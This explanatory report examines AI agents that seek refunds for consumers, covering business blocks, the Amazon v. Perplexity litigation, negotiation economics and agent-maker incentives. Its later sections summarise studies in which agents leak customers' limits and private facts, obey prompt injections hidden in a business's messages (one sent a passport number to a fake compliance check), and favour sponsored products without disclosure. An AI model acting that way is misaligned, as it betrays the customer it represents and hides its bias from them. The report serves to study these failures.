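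A second worker, who tries to retain customers for a credit-card company, says calls from AI agents are still relatively rare. One caller asked her how to reach a representative like her, and she suspects these agents are mapping the phone system. Her company doesn't allow her to ask whether a caller is an AI. Only the cardholder can cancel a card, so an agent that reaches her may still have to bring in its user.

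James Bednar of TTEC, which runs call centres for other businesses, told the same reporters that many of the AI calls it handles come from businesses, such as a small medical practice seeking an insurer's approval for a procedure. Calls from consumers' own agents are less common but growing. In *AI is calling. How do you answer?*, a 1to1 Media podcast with TTEC's experts, Bednar also names health care as the area where this is already happening. So the flood that Birnbaum describes is mostly a forecast. Fraud is a more immediate concern, because criminals can use the same technology to make thousands of calls a day and collect personal details.

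Banks and airlines that restrict agents mainly cite concerns about passwords. An agent that logs in with a customer's password looks exactly like the customer to the bank and has the same permissions, according to National Law Review's *Major Banks Move to Block or Limit Customer-Directed AI Agents*. JPMorgan Chase says this is why it doesn't let third parties log in with customers' credentials. United Airlines gave similar reasons on November 11, according to O'Connell's *United is the first airline to ban bookings from Meta's AI agent*. It said that agents might buy tickets or spend frequent-flyer miles by mistake, and that a human has to confirm at check-in that the bags contain no explosives or other banned items.

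Neale Mahoney, Groundwork's co-author, told CBS News that businesses block agents because agents make it harder for them to increase revenue. Several businesses do have money at stake, apart from any security concerns. By one estimate, banks could lose $47 billion a year if agents moved customers' savings from accounts that pay almost nothing to ones that pay 3% or more. Amazon earns a great deal from advertisements that an agent will never look at. United's chief executive, Scott Kirby, said the day before the airline's statement that he didn't want to create "another middleman".

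A business can have a selfish motive and still be right about the risk. Boris Kreiman, whose company builds AI agents, told O'Connell that both explanations of United's ban are true. He pointed out that banks had faced the same problem with budgeting apps and solved it with limited access, spending caps and approval of each transaction. That seems better than a ban, which may push customers into giving their passwords to less careful services. It is also hard to tell how large the danger is now. Jamie Dimon, JPMorgan's chief executive, warned of thousands of rogue agents, but the broker Charles Schwab says it blocks only 10 to 20 attempts a week. The argument about passwords also doesn't apply to an agent that sends a complaint from the customer's own email address and never logs in.

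### Blocks, identity checks and partnerships

Amazon blocked Meta's Muse on September 21, 2026. Amazon alleged that Muse appeared to capture and store customers' credentials without identifying itself as an AI agent, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Meta's viral AI agent can now book travel and shop for you*. Meta had said in its launch announcement that passwords go into secure storage where Muse can't see them. Amazon also relies on its contract with shoppers, telling unauthorized agents that continued access violates conditions customers have agreed to, in a notice quoted in Cybernews' *JPMorgan blocks outside AI agents from customer accounts*.

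Although JPMorgan and Citigroup block agents, they still let customers share some account information through approved services such as Plaid, which can read data but can't move money. Wells Fargo allows agents but changed its terms so that customers use them at their own risk. For a JPMorgan customer disputing a card charge, this probably means that an agent can help with the evidence and wording, but the customer has to log in and file the dispute.

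On the phone, a business's simplest defence against an agent is to hang up, as many already do to Muse. Others ask for more proof of identity. TTEC's systems flag AI callers partly because they ring from a number that isn't on the customer's file, and the agents often can't answer the security questions. Bednar thinks stricter checks may be an indirect way of keeping agents out. The checks also make calls longer for every human customer, including those who have never used an agent.

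Businesses can also use their own agents to handle refund requests. *When Bots Say No, Customers Don’t Let Go* (2025), by the consultancy Bain, argues that customers will grumble but eventually move on when an employee refuses them, but will insist on speaking to a person when a bot does. This is plausible but unproven, because the article relies on low satisfaction scores for complicated digital requests and doesn't compare the same refusal from a bot and a person. A customer's agent can ask for a human with almost no effort, and presumably will whenever its instructions allow, even though it won't feel insulted by a bot's refusal.

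At that point the two sides may be in what The Business Times calls a costly arms race. The customer pays for an agent that pushes harder, the business pays for one that resists better, and refunds might end up about where they started. Both would save money if neither had bought an agent, but neither wants to be the only one without one. This race is most likely over concessions, where there is always something to argue about, and least likely where the business can look up what it owes and pay it.

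Some retailers have chosen to cooperate. Shopify, whose software runs many online shops, is letting Meta's Muse use its checkout system, and Mint's *Amazon wants shoppers to use Alexa, not Meta's Muse* also lists Walmart and Best Buy as Meta's partners. Amazon prefers to steer customers to its own assistant, Alexa for shopping, whose American users spend 50% more per order than other shoppers, according to its chief executive. These arrangements are for purchases, and a shop that welcomes them may be much less willing to let the same agent request refunds.

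### Amazon v. Perplexity

The main lawsuit over whether agents may use a website against its owner's wishes began in November 2025, when Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity. Perplexity's browser, Comet, has an optional assistant that can log in to a user's Amazon account and shop there. Amazon had told Perplexity to keep the assistant off its site, and sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, and a similar California law.

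Amazon won at first, when Judge Maxine Chesney granted a preliminary injunction on March 9, 2026. The order would have kept the assistant off Amazon while the case continued. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains that she relied on *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, a 2016 appeals court decision. In that case, a company kept triggering messages through Facebook after Facebook told it to stop, and the court held the company liable even though its users had agreed to the messages.

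The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, threw out the injunction on August 4. Its reasoning depends on how Comet works. The browser runs on the user's own computer and requests pages from Amazon. The assistant sends screenshots of those pages to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions but never contact Amazon's servers directly. The hacking law applies to a person who "accesses" a computer, and Smith (2026), writing for the court in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI*, said that the user is the person who accesses Amazon and the assistant is a tool. The judges also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could make criminals of ordinary shoppers. They found Amazon's evidence of security risks limited, noting that only one of the risks its expert described involved a shopping website, and that site wasn't Amazon.

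The decision is only a limited victory for customers. It concerns a preliminary order under two hacking laws, and the court expressly left open whether Perplexity might be liable in other ways. In a footnote, the court added that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service for users. If the user is the one accessing Amazon, the user may also be the one breaking those terms. The ruling seems most helpful to an agent that works through a browser on the customer's own machine, as a coding agent often does. The facts would be different for an agent that opens the shop's website from its maker's data centre, and the court said it wasn't deciding what would happen on a different record.

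Amazon tried again, and on September 10 the Ninth Circuit refused to change its decision (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). Amazon then filed an amended complaint. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports Amazon's accusation that Perplexity had told the appeals court something its own servers contradicted. If Amazon can prove that, it could weaken the factual basis of the August ruling. On December 1 a federal judge in California dismissed parts of the amended suit but let Amazon pursue its claims about the assistant on iPhones and iPads (Eslinger, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*, 2026).

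## What the agent knows, reveals and believes

Even when a business is willing to deal with an agent, the agent may know too little about what the customer wants, tell the business too much, or believe something false that the business tells it. Any of these can cost the customer money, even if the agent writes good emails.

### What a short instruction leaves out

The instruction "Get my money back for the coffee machine" doesn't tell the agent whether the customer would accept store credit, whether they want to keep their account with the shop, or when to give up. Consumer Reports' *Designing AI Agents That Work for You, Part 1* gives the example of a traveller who wants a refund for airport Wi-Fi that didn't work, but accepts the provider's offer of a generous coupon instead. Someone who never expected to use that airport again would rather have the cash, but might have given an agent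 the same instruction.

Preference elicitation is economists' term for finding out what someone wants. In Project Deal, Anthropic had Claude interview each employee for less than ten minutes, and the agents then traded without consulting anyone. One agent guessed an employee's taste very well but didn't know what he owned, so it bought him a snowboard identical to the one he already had.

Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) tested how well an agent could learn its owner's preferences from a short chat. Employees talked with Claude for about five minutes about what they liked to read, then ranked ten books. The agent's ranking agreed with its owner's on 61% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Anthropic calls this surprisingly good for such a short chat, but it also found that the market fell short mostly because agents lacked information about their owners, not because they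 traded badly. Taste in books is hard to describe, but a customer can say in a few seconds whether they would accept store credit, provided the agent asks.

Asking the customer is usually worth the time. Suppose a shop offers $160 in cash or $200 in credit. A customer who buys coffee beans there every month might value the credit at $190, and one who won't return might value it at $80. An agent that always takes cash costs the regular customer $30, and one that always takes credit costs the other customer $80. A question takes a minute, worth about 33 cents at $20 an hour.

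A long interview before every dispute would bring back some of the hassle that agents remove. If instructing the agent takes 16 minutes instead of six, the smallest sum worth claiming at a 40% chance of success rises from $5 to about $13. The agent can save time by asking only when the answer would change what it does, for example when an offer of credit arrives. It can also look in the inbox for clues to the customer's preferences, such as store credit from last year that the customer never spent.

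The agent's information can also go out of date. Consumer Reports points out that customers sometimes deal with the business directly, and the agent won't know unless someone tells it. Customers also change their minds. In *Faithful Delegates?*, Liu (2026) had 17 language models negotiate for a simulated customer, who sometimes set a stricter limit partway through. After such a change, 13% of the agreements the models reached met the old limit but not the new one.

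### What it costs if the shop learns the minimum

With a bargaining range of $150 to $220, the coffee-machine customer and the shop are really dividing $70. Neither knows that. As *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) explains, each side has to infer from the negotiation how wide the range is, or whether there is one at all. The outcome depends on what share of the range the customer gets:

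settlement = $150 + customer's share × $70

An even split gives the customer $185. If the shop learns that the customer would accept $150 and can make a final offer, it will offer about $150, leaving the customer with none of the range. The leak costs the customer $35 compared with an even split. It costs more when the agent is a good negotiator: one that would have won 80% of the range, for a refund of $206, loses $56.

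This assumes that the shop can stick to its offer. The shop would still rather pay $200 than fail to settle, so an agent that refuses $150 and writes again the next day might get more. The leak does the most damage when the shop can close the case, or when the agent accepts anything at or above its minimum.

Liu tested what happens when an agent reveals the customer's limit, using simulated negotiations with businesses such as refund desks, insurers and hospital billing offices. A program with fixed rules played the business. If the agent stated the customer's minimum, the program offered exactly that sum and went no higher. Liu scored each settlement on a scale from 0, the customer's limit, to 1, the best result that a faithful agent could get. A rule-based agent that did not reveal the limit averaged 0.70, which in the coffee-machine dispute would be about $199. When Liu added one sentence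 stating the limit, the agent's score fell to 0.00.

That zero results from how Liu programmed the business, so it is weak evidence about real refund desks. It is more worrying that the language models gave the limit away without any prompting from Liu in 2% to 80% of negotiations, depending on the model. Of the 17 models, 16 stated the limit more often than they broke it. In one case, an agent using Gemma-4-26B-A4B, one of the two most discreet models in the test, was negotiating with an internet provider that had offered a $140 credit. The agent replied that its client would settle for $165 but would file a complaint if she didn't get at least $145, and the provider gave her $145.

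A leak may cost the customer less against the AI agents that businesses use now. In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) told some bargaining agents the other side's limit, and Liu cites their work as evidence that language models often fail to exploit it. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) found that agents given the other side's preferences understood them but didn't reliably get better terms. Customers shouldn't rely on this, because a business could add a rule to its software that offers customers whatever minimum they name, and a human employee would probably do the same without being told.

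The agent can also reveal the minimum through its offers. Suppose it moves halfway towards the minimum each time, from $300 to $225 and then to $187.50. The steps are $75 and $37.50, and a shop that expects them to keep halving can work out that the offers are approaching $150. Liu didn't count leaks of this kind, so the real total may be higher.

### Keeping a secret without lying

Liu takes the agent's duties from the American law of agency, which governs people who act for others. Confidentiality means not revealing the customer's limit, weaknesses or sensitive facts. Liu defines candour as making no false factual claims on the customer's behalf. An agent can meet both duties by declining to answer. If the shop asks for the lowest figure the customer would accept, the agent can say that it won't discuss that and repeat its request for $300. This doesn't deceive the shop, which hasn't revealed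 its own figure of $220 either. Telling the shop that the customer has refused to consider anything below $250 would breach the duty of candour, because it isn't true.

Sharing some facts with the shop helps the customer. For example, the agent should send the receipt, because the shop has to find the order before it can refund it. The business in Liu's simulation is designed to raise its maximum when the agent shares evidence that counts under the business's policy, which is a sensible assumption.

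The agent can also help the customer by telling the shop about a good alternative to settling. For example, the customer might be able to get a chargeback, in which their bank takes the card payment back from the shop. Suppose they have a 70% chance of recovering the $300 and would spend half an hour on it, with their time valued at $20 an hour. The chargeback is then worth $200 on average, so the customer should refuse any settlement below $200. If the shop would pay up to $220, splitting the difference now gives the customer $210 instead of $185. The threat only works if the shop believes it, so the agent should first check that the card's rules cover a machine that broke after 40 days. It should also ask whether the customer minds risking their account with the shop.

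Revealing the customer's weaknesses hurts the customer's position. If the shop learns that the customer has no other way to get the money, or needs it by Friday, it can hold out. After such an admission, the business in Liu's simulation concedes at most half of what it could otherwise have conceded above the customer's limit.

If customers with receipts always send them, a shop will assume that a customer who sends nothing has no receipt. The lowest refund a customer would accept is easier to keep secret. Hardly anyone announces it, so the shop can't infer much from not hearing it.

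### How often agents leak private facts

A coding agent with access to an inbox may read about its user's salary, health and family while looking for a receipt. Researchers who test what agents do with such facts often use the theory of contextual integrity, which holds that sharing information violates privacy when it breaks the norms of the setting the information came from. For example, a patient expects a doctor, but not a loan officer, to know their diagnosis.

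*ConVerse* (Gomaa, Salem and Abdelnabi, 2025) tested seven models as personal assistants dealing with a service provider's agent over travel, property or insurance. The provider's agent tried to extract private facts by giving plausible reasons for wanting them. For instance, it might ask about someone's retirement plans, saying the answer would help it find a suitable home. These attempts succeeded 64% of the time on average. In the travel tests, the rate ranged from 28% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 89% for GPT-5.

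*Loose Lips* (Sharma, Hussain and colleagues, 2026) reported much lower rates. The researchers created 4,410 pairings of two agents, gave each agent the memories of an invented person, and set tasks such as negotiating with a landlord. The seven models, all with freely available weights, fully revealed only about 1% to 5% of the facts that were inappropriate for the task. These rates aren't directly comparable with ConVerse's, because the partner agents weren't trying to extract secrets and the researchers counted every off-limits fact, not just one that an attacker wanted. Even 5% is a lot if the agent knows enough, since an agent with 100 facts to keep private would reveal five of them.

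Leakage rose up to threefold when conversations went from one turn to six, which is a bad sign for long refund disputes. *Beyond Jailbreaking* (2025) describes one way this can happen, where an attacker pieces together a secret from answers that each look harmless. A shop might learn that the customer is moving house, then that the move is on Friday, and conclude that the customer needs a quick settlement.

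Both teams also found that models which did more of the task tended to leak more. In Sharma and colleagues' test, Llama 3.1 8B leaked less than 1% of the off-limits facts, but shared only about a quarter of the facts the task required. An agent that leaks little may therefore be one that doesn't help much. A better solution is to share less detail. In one of Gomaa and colleagues' examples, a property agent needs to know that the buyer wants a guest room, but not who visits, how often or from where. The assistants they tested did this badly, and Claude Sonnet 4 revealed the raw details in more than 90% of the property and insurance tests where a summary would have been enough.

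Telling an agent to be discreet may not be enough. *MAGPIE* (Juneja, Pasupulati and colleagues, 2025) counts partial leaks as well as full ones, since a hint can be as harmful as the fact itself. In one version of the test, the agent gets a list of exactly which facts are private, and a customer could include such a list in the mandate. But when Liu gave one model a checklist of its duties, its rate of faithful results didn't change significantly. A different set of instructions reduced breaches but cut the share of negotiations that ended in a deal from 59% to 26%.

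A separate check on what the agent is about to share seems more promising. In *Privacy in Action*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) added a check based on contextual integrity, which reduced leakage from 36% to 7% with DeepSeek-R1 and from 33% to 8% with GPT-4o. They say the agents stayed just as helpful.

The safest approach is to keep the secret from the negotiating agent. One agent could search the inbox and save the invoice and the relevant terms in a folder. A second agent, with access only to that folder, could then write to the shop. A small program could compare each offer with the $150 minimum and return only "refuse" or "ask the customer", so the second agent wouldn't know the minimum and couldn't reveal it. The shop might still guess it from the agent's refusals.

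Gomaa and colleagues tested leading models from 2025, and Liu and Sharma's team tested open models, most of them fairly small. The leading models of late 2026 may leak much less, but these experiments can't show whether they do.

### What a business can make the agent believe

A business can also mislead an agent. An employee might falsely say that the law forbids refunds after 30 days, either as a tactic or by mistake. Gomaa and colleagues' assistants had no trusted source to check such claims against. A coding agent can look them up, but it may not do so.

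In some of Liu's negotiations, the business invented a legal or policy cap on what it could pay. This had no significant effect on how often the agents stayed within their mandates or kept the customer's secrets. But any agreement within the mandate counts as a success, so an agent that believed the cap and took $150 instead of $185 would still pass. The agents did worse when the business falsely said that its offer was final and that no one could review it, and ignored the evidence. They escalated in only 56% of these cases, although they always had a way to do so.

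A business can also influence the agent by naming a figure first, a tactic psychologists call anchoring. Cosentino and colleagues found that opening offers largely determined the final agreements between agents, and what each side actually valued mattered much less. The shop's $60 in store credit could work as an anchor, and a mandate to open at $300 gives the agent its own figure.

For *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), Bansal, Hua and colleagues, mostly at Microsoft, built a simulated market in which customers' agents ordered from restaurants or hired contractors. The agents chose the first proposal they received 60% to 100% of the time, and almost never the third. A refund dispute usually involves only one business, so the result doesn't transfer directly, but an agent with the same habit might take the shop's first acceptable offer without asking for more.

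Bansal and colleagues also tested whether a business could win orders by putting misleading text in its description. They tried fake awards, invented reviews, scare stories about competitors, and two strengths of prompt injection, which is text written to make an agent act against its instructions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost completely. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly did too, although the stronger injection had some effect on Gemini in the restaurant market. Injections often redirected all payments from GPT-4o and two smaller open models to the dishonest business, and the fake awards and reviews also won it extra payments from them.

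Newer results suggest the problem persists, at least in open models. Liu put instructions inside the business's messages, and the models followed them in 5% to 57% of cases. Injecting instructions this way raised the share of negotiations with a breach of duty by 16 percentage points, more than any other tactic tested. In one case, Gemma-4-12B sent a customer's passport number and home address in response to a fake compliance check.

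Resisting manipulation and keeping secrets seem to be partly separate skills. In ConVerse, Claude Sonnet 4 fell for 11% of the attempts to make it misuse its tools or choose something the user didn't want, but leaked private facts in 73% of the privacy tests. GPT-5 did poorly on both, at 60% and 85%. Attempts to sell the agent something extra worked about half the time in travel and property, and two-thirds of the time in insurance. A shop could try the same tactic when a customer wants a refund for a broken machine, by offering a discount on a more expensive one.

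Prompt injection is probably a greater danger from other sources than from a well-known retailer, which would risk its reputation by hiding instructions in its emails. A coding agent that searches an inbox reads messages from anyone who has the address, including fraudsters. The shop may have a genuine reason to ask for the last digits of a card, but the agent can't always tell a real identity check from a pretext. Consumer Reports proposes that the agent ask permission before using personal data, which only helps if the customer doesn't approve every request out of habit.

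### An email about a dropped machine

Suppose that while looking for the coffee machine's invoice, the agent finds an email the customer sent to their sister on day 38, saying the machine had fallen off the counter that morning. The machine stopped working two days later. The customer hasn't told the agent about the fall.

The agent must keep the email confidential, which means not forwarding it or telling the shop about it without permission, because the customer wrote it to a relative and gave the agent access to the inbox to find a receipt. The agent must also be candid, so it can't tell the shop that nothing happened to the machine. Before writing to the shop, it should ask the customer about the email, because it may have misunderstood. The email doesn't prove that the fall caused the fault, and the customer may know that the machine worked fine the next day.

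What the agent can write after that depends on the claim:

| Basis of the claim | What the agent would be asserting | How the fall matters |
|---|---|---|
| Goodwill | The machine stopped working after 40 days | The agent can ask without giving a cause, but can't blame a defect |
| Manufacturer's warranty | A defect caused the fault | If the warranty excludes accidents, the fall may defeat the claim |
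| Accidental-damage cover | The customer damaged the machine by accident | The fall is the reason for the claim |

The goodwill request is the easiest to make without mentioning the email, until the shop asks whether anyone dropped the machine. The agent can decline to answer, but the shop will probably assume someone did. If the customer wants to keep the fall private, the agent may have to give up the request.

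The warranty claim is harder, because filing it means asserting that the machine was defective. If the form has a question about accidents, the agent can't truthfully tick "no", and leaving the box empty may mislead the manufacturer or stall the claim. The customer can let the agent disclose the fall and argue that it didn't cause the fault, or drop the claim. There is little evidence on what agents do in this position. Liu released a method for judging false claims made to the business, but published no results from it.

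If the customer's card or a protection plan covers accidental damage, the customer should want the agent to disclose the fall. An agent that treated the email only as a secret might never look for that coverage, and could miss the one claim that would pay for the machine.

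## Whose interests the agent serves

An agent is loyal if it pursues the customer's interests even when they conflict with those of the agent's maker, the business or anyone else. Loyalty differs from obedience, which means doing what the customer said, and from skill, which is the ability to get a good result. A skilled but disloyal agent might hide the lowest refund the customer would accept and recognize every false claim the shop makes, but still accept a poor offer because more work would cost its maker money.

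Suppose the agent settles the coffee-machine dispute for $150 in cash when the shop would have paid $205. The agent was obedient, because the mandate allowed any cash settlement of $150 or more. If it accepted because it believed a false claim that the shop couldn't pay more, it lacked skill. If it accepted because its maker had set it to close cases quickly and save on computing, it lacked loyalty. The customer gets $150 either way and can't tell the reason from the amount alone. A better test is whether the agent would have acted differently if its maker had nothing to gain.

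Loyalty can also mean questioning an instruction. If a customer tells the agent to take store credit, and the agent then finds a warranty that entitles the customer to a full refund, a loyal agent tells the customer before accepting the credit. If the customer still wants the credit, the agent should accept it.

### Hidden effort and conflicting aims

Economists call this the principal-agent problem. In *Theory of the Firm*, Jensen and Meckling (1976) described a relationship in which one person, the principal, hires another to perform a service and delegates some decisions to them. If both want the most for themselves, the person hired won't always do what is best for the principal. Jensen and Meckling divided the resulting costs into what the principal spends on monitoring, what the person hired spends on guaranteeing good behaviour, and the loss that remains. In the refund dispute, these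 might be the time the customer spends reading the agent's messages, the price of an outside audit that the agent's maker buys to reassure customers, and the money the agent still fails to win.

Holmström (1979) showed in *Moral Hazard and Observability* why pay only partly aligns a representative's interests with the customer's. The customer sees the result but not the effort, and the result also depends on luck. A customer who gets $150 can't tell whether the representative gave up early or the shop was unusually stubborn. Paying by results encourages effort, but it also makes the representative's income depend on luck, and a representative who dislikes risk will want more money in return. The best contract therefore usually gives the representative only part of the gain, which leaves some temptation to do less. Holmström also showed that extra information about effort, even if imperfect,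 can improve the contract. A coding agent's message log provides this kind of information.

The customer's conflict of interest is mostly with the agent's maker, since a language model doesn't get tired or work for a bonus. The maker chooses the model, the standing instructions and how long the agent may work on each case. *Monetizing Intelligence* (2026), a study of how AI platforms earn money, treats the quality of the model as a business decision, because a platform that shows advertisements has to choose how much capability to give the people who don't pay. A maker with millions of users has less reason to fear bad luck than the individuals in Holmström's model, because one stubborn shop hardly affects its income, but it still has to pay for the computing.

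### What each way of paying rewards

Suppose the agent maker charges 30% of whatever the customer recovers, and the shop has offered $185. Another phone call would raise the offer to $205 but cost the maker $8, mostly for a human assistant. The maker would earn an extra $6 and lose $2 overall, so its agent stops. The call was worth making, because it would have produced $20 for $8, and the customer would have kept $14 of that. In general, under a success fee the maker has reason to continue only if

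fee percentage × increase in settlement > cost of the extra work

A higher fee could fix this, but it can leave the customer worse off. A 40% fee would just cover the cost of the call. The customer would keep $123 of the $205, compared with $129.50 of the $185 under the original fee.

A better fee would be a high percentage of only the part that takes effort to win. If the maker took half of everything above $150, the call would earn it $10, more than the $8 cost, and the customer would keep $177.50. However, the maker would earn nothing from a settlement at the minimum, so it might refuse difficult cases or ask for payment in advance. The customer could also reduce the fee by pretending their minimum was higher.

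A subscription removes even the $6, because the customer pays the same $20 a month whether the shop pays $185 or $205. The call then only costs the maker $8. The maker might still place it to keep the subscriber. If each subscriber brings in $120 of profit over the next year, the call is worth making when it raises the chance that the customer stays by more than 6.7 percentage points. But a customer who can't tell that $205 was available has no reason to cancel over receiving $185.

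The table compares the same $8 call under five arrangements. The usage charge and the shop's commission are invented figures.

| How the maker earns money | What the maker gains from the call | What the maker has reason to do |
|---|---|---|
| 30% success fee | $6 − $8 = −$2 | Settle early, and prefer cash to a repair |
| Subscription | −$8 | Limit the work it does for each customer |
| $10 usage charge per call | $10 − $8 = $2, even if the shop refuses | Continue after there is nothing left to win |
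| 2% commission from the shop on sales | −$8, and perhaps the $6 it earned when the customer bought the machine | Suggest credit or a replacement |
| Advertising | −$8 | Show the customer more products |

An agent's maker has the most direct conflict of interest over a refund when it earns commission from the business. Shops that pay commission on referred sales often take it back when the buyer returns the goods, so the maker could lose money by winning the refund. A success fee gives the maker and the customer a shared interest in getting the refund, but the maker also earns it when the shop would have paid after one email.

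### What estate agents do with their own houses

The best-known evidence about percentage fees comes from human estate agents. Levitt and Syverson (2008), in *Market Distortions When Agents Are Better Informed*, studied nearly 100,000 home sales in the Chicago suburbs, including about 3,300 in which the estate agent owned the house and so kept all of any increase in price. After adjusting for differences between the houses, they found that agents' own houses sold for 3.7% more and stayed on the market 9.5 days longer than clients' houses.

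On a $300,000 house, a 3.7% higher price is an extra $11,100. An agent who personally keeps 1.5% of the price would earn only about $167 of that by persuading a client to wait, but would keep the full $11,100 by waiting to sell their own house.

Agents may own houses that are better in ways the data don't record, or be more willing to wait than people who have to move. Levitt and Syverson couldn't rule out these explanations completely, but the gap was larger where agents had a greater information advantage over their clients, as one would expect if agents were using that advantage.

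An AI agent can wait ten days and send another email for a few cents, so its maker gains less from a quick settlement than an estate agent does. The temptation to settle quickly is probably greatest in disputes that need long phone calls or human assistants. The maker may also be earning money from the shop, whereas an estate agent has no reason to care which buyer pays.

### Rocket Money changes its fee

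Rocket Money is a personal finance app that cancels subscriptions and negotiates bills. It used to charge a success fee of 35% to 60% of the customer's first-year savings. Since November 2, 2026, it has charged no success fee and has offered negotiation only within its Premium+ subscription, which costs $15 a month plus tax.

Whether the subscription is cheaper than the old fee depends on the saving. A discount of $20 a month saves $240 in the first year. The old fee of 35% to 60% would have been between $84 and $144, while a year of Premium+ costs $180. A customer who subscribes for the whole year but wants only one negotiation pays less than before if that negotiation saves more than $300 (compared with a 60% fee) or about $514 (compared with a 35% fee). A customer whose provider refuses to lower the bill used to pay nothing and now pays for the subscription.

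Rocket Money's old fee depended only on first-year savings, so it earned as much from a promotional discount that ended after 12 months as from a permanent price cut of the same size. Under the subscription, it has no direct financial reason to win either one. It also limits members to one negotiation at a time. This controls its costs but gives it some reason to work slowly, since a customer with three bills may stay subscribed until all three are done. There is no evidence that it works slowly.

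The old system also had a conflict of interest over the size of the fee. EPIC's *In the Matter of Rocket Companies, Inc* (2022), a complaint from the Electronic Privacy Information Center to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, alleged that Rocket Money used "dark patterns", or misleading screen designs, to push users into paying it a higher percentage. This is an advocacy group's allegation rather than a regulator's finding, but it does show that a maker with good reason to bargain hard with the cable company can still have an incentive to act against its own customer.

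Rocket Money's newer agent, Rowan, takes requests by text message. In Anthropic's *Rocket Money on building agents that fix their own code*, Aaron Dignan, who runs product and AI at Rocket Money, says that if Rowan ends up calling a company 30,000 times a day, the best move will be to agree on a direct software connection. That would save both sides a lot of time, but it would also make Rocket Money dependent on companies it negotiates against. A cable company, for example, could offer a quick standard discount on the understanding that Rowan won't ask for more. Dignan expects Rocket Money to use its size to pressure companies for consumers' benefit, and he mentions no payments from them.

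### Meta's plan to charge the business

Muse, Meta's agent, is free for most users, with paid plans at $20 and $100 a month. It launched without advertising, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026). In *Introducing Muse* (2026), Meta also promises not to share users' conversations with its advertising systems. That promise protects customers from ads elsewhere that are targeted using those conversations, but it doesn't settle who pays Meta when Muse acts for them.

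Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wants Muse to make money from transactions. In an interview for Sources' *Mark Zuckerberg on Muse, Meta's biggest AI bet yet*, he spoke of taking "a very small cut", potentially from the businesses. Engadget's *Mark Zuckerberg says Meta is 'entering a new phase' with Muse* reports that he later told investors that Meta would build tools to charge businesses for transactions Muse carries out, and that users were spending an average of $200 per purchase. He expects Muse to bring in more per American user than Meta's existing apps, which earn several hundred dollars a year. If Meta took 2% of each $200 purchase, it would need 75 purchases a year from each user to earn $300 per user. Meta would therefore need much larger cuts, very frequent shopping or a lot of subscription income. Larger cuts or frequent shopping would give it a strong interest in what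 people buy.

Meta is also considering a fee for saving people money, its president Dina Powell McCormick told CNBC, as reported in International Business Times' *Meta Takes Muse AI Agent to 200 Million Small Businesses*. According to Digiday's *Future of Marketing Briefing*, the merchant would pay whether Muse helps someone buy, sell or save, unlike an ordinary success fee, which the customer pays. A cable company would have no obvious reason to pay Meta for lowering a customer's bill unless the discount stopped the customer from leaving. In that case, Meta would have an incentive to have Muse recommend staying, even if a rival's plan was cheaper.

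These are plans, and PYMNTS's *Is Muse Really the Answer to Meta's AI Woes?* notes that few companies have tested merchant commissions. But Lindsay Owens, who runs Groundwork Collaborative, told CBS News that companies could be steering users towards products that earn the companies commissions, which is a reasonable concern.

Meta may also end up on both sides of a dispute, because it now offers Muse for Small Business, which can talk to a shop's customers and manage its stock. If the coffee-machine shop used it, one company's software would both request the refund and decide whether to grant it. A lawyer generally can't represent both sides of a dispute, and if the conflict is serious enough, the clients' consent doesn't change that. Separate copies of Muse might keep each side's secrets, but Meta, which earns money from both sides, would still have to decide how hard each copy should bargain.

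### Whether models favour a sponsor

Several experiments have tested what models do when their operator earns more from one choice than another. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, had 23 models act as assistants on a flight-booking site. The standing instructions encouraged but did not require them to favour sponsoring airlines. Each model had to recommend either a cheap flight or a sponsored one at nearly twice the price.

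Of the 23 models, 18 chose the sponsored flight over a cheaper one more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast did so 83% of the time, GPT-5.1 50%, Gemini 3 Pro 37% and Claude 4.5 Opus 28%. The models recommended the sponsored flight to 64% of users who seemed well off and 49% of those who didn't. That is worrying for a customer whose agent reads their inbox, where it can find much better evidence of their income. Claude 4.5 Opus chose the sponsored flight least often of these four, but it failed to disclose the sponsorship 98% of the time.

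All these models were told to help the sponsor, so the experiment shows how often models put the operator's wishes above the user's interests. It does not show whether agents on the market receive such instructions. It also covers only shopping, where the model just has to name a product. In a refund dispute, an agent could favour the shop by asking for less or giving up sooner, and none of these experiments measured that.

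*Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test on ten open models and two from OpenAI. The open models recommended the sponsored flight 46.9% of the time on average, ranging from 17% to 81%. When the user first asked for a neutral comparison table, the rate fell to 1.0%, and for the two OpenAI models it fell from 53% to zero. In a dispute, a customer could likewise ask for a table of every remedy (cash, repair, replacement, credit and chargeback) before the agent recommends one. Nobody has tested whether this works in disputes, and it can't help if the agent leaves a remedy out.

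Maier and colleagues' first attempt produced a rate of only 4.7%. The model grading the answers had run out of room to reply, and the program counted its empty replies as "unclear". The exact percentages in this field, including those from Wu's team, therefore deserve some caution.

The best evidence on people comes from Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*. The researchers secretly marked one in five e-books in a real catalogue as sponsored, then asked 2,012 people to choose one from the catalogue. The table shows how often people chose a sponsored book and how accurately they identified the books the system had promoted. People who noticed no bias scored zero for accuracy.

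| How people chose | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy in spotting promotion |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine with sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chat with sponsored books first, neutrally described | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chat that tried to persuade them | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chat that persuaded them and hid its intent | 40.7% | 9.5% |

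The effect came from persuasion, since placing sponsored books first in a chat made no significant difference compared with search. The labels didn't significantly reduce the effect of persuasion, which suggests that disclosure alone may not solve the problem.

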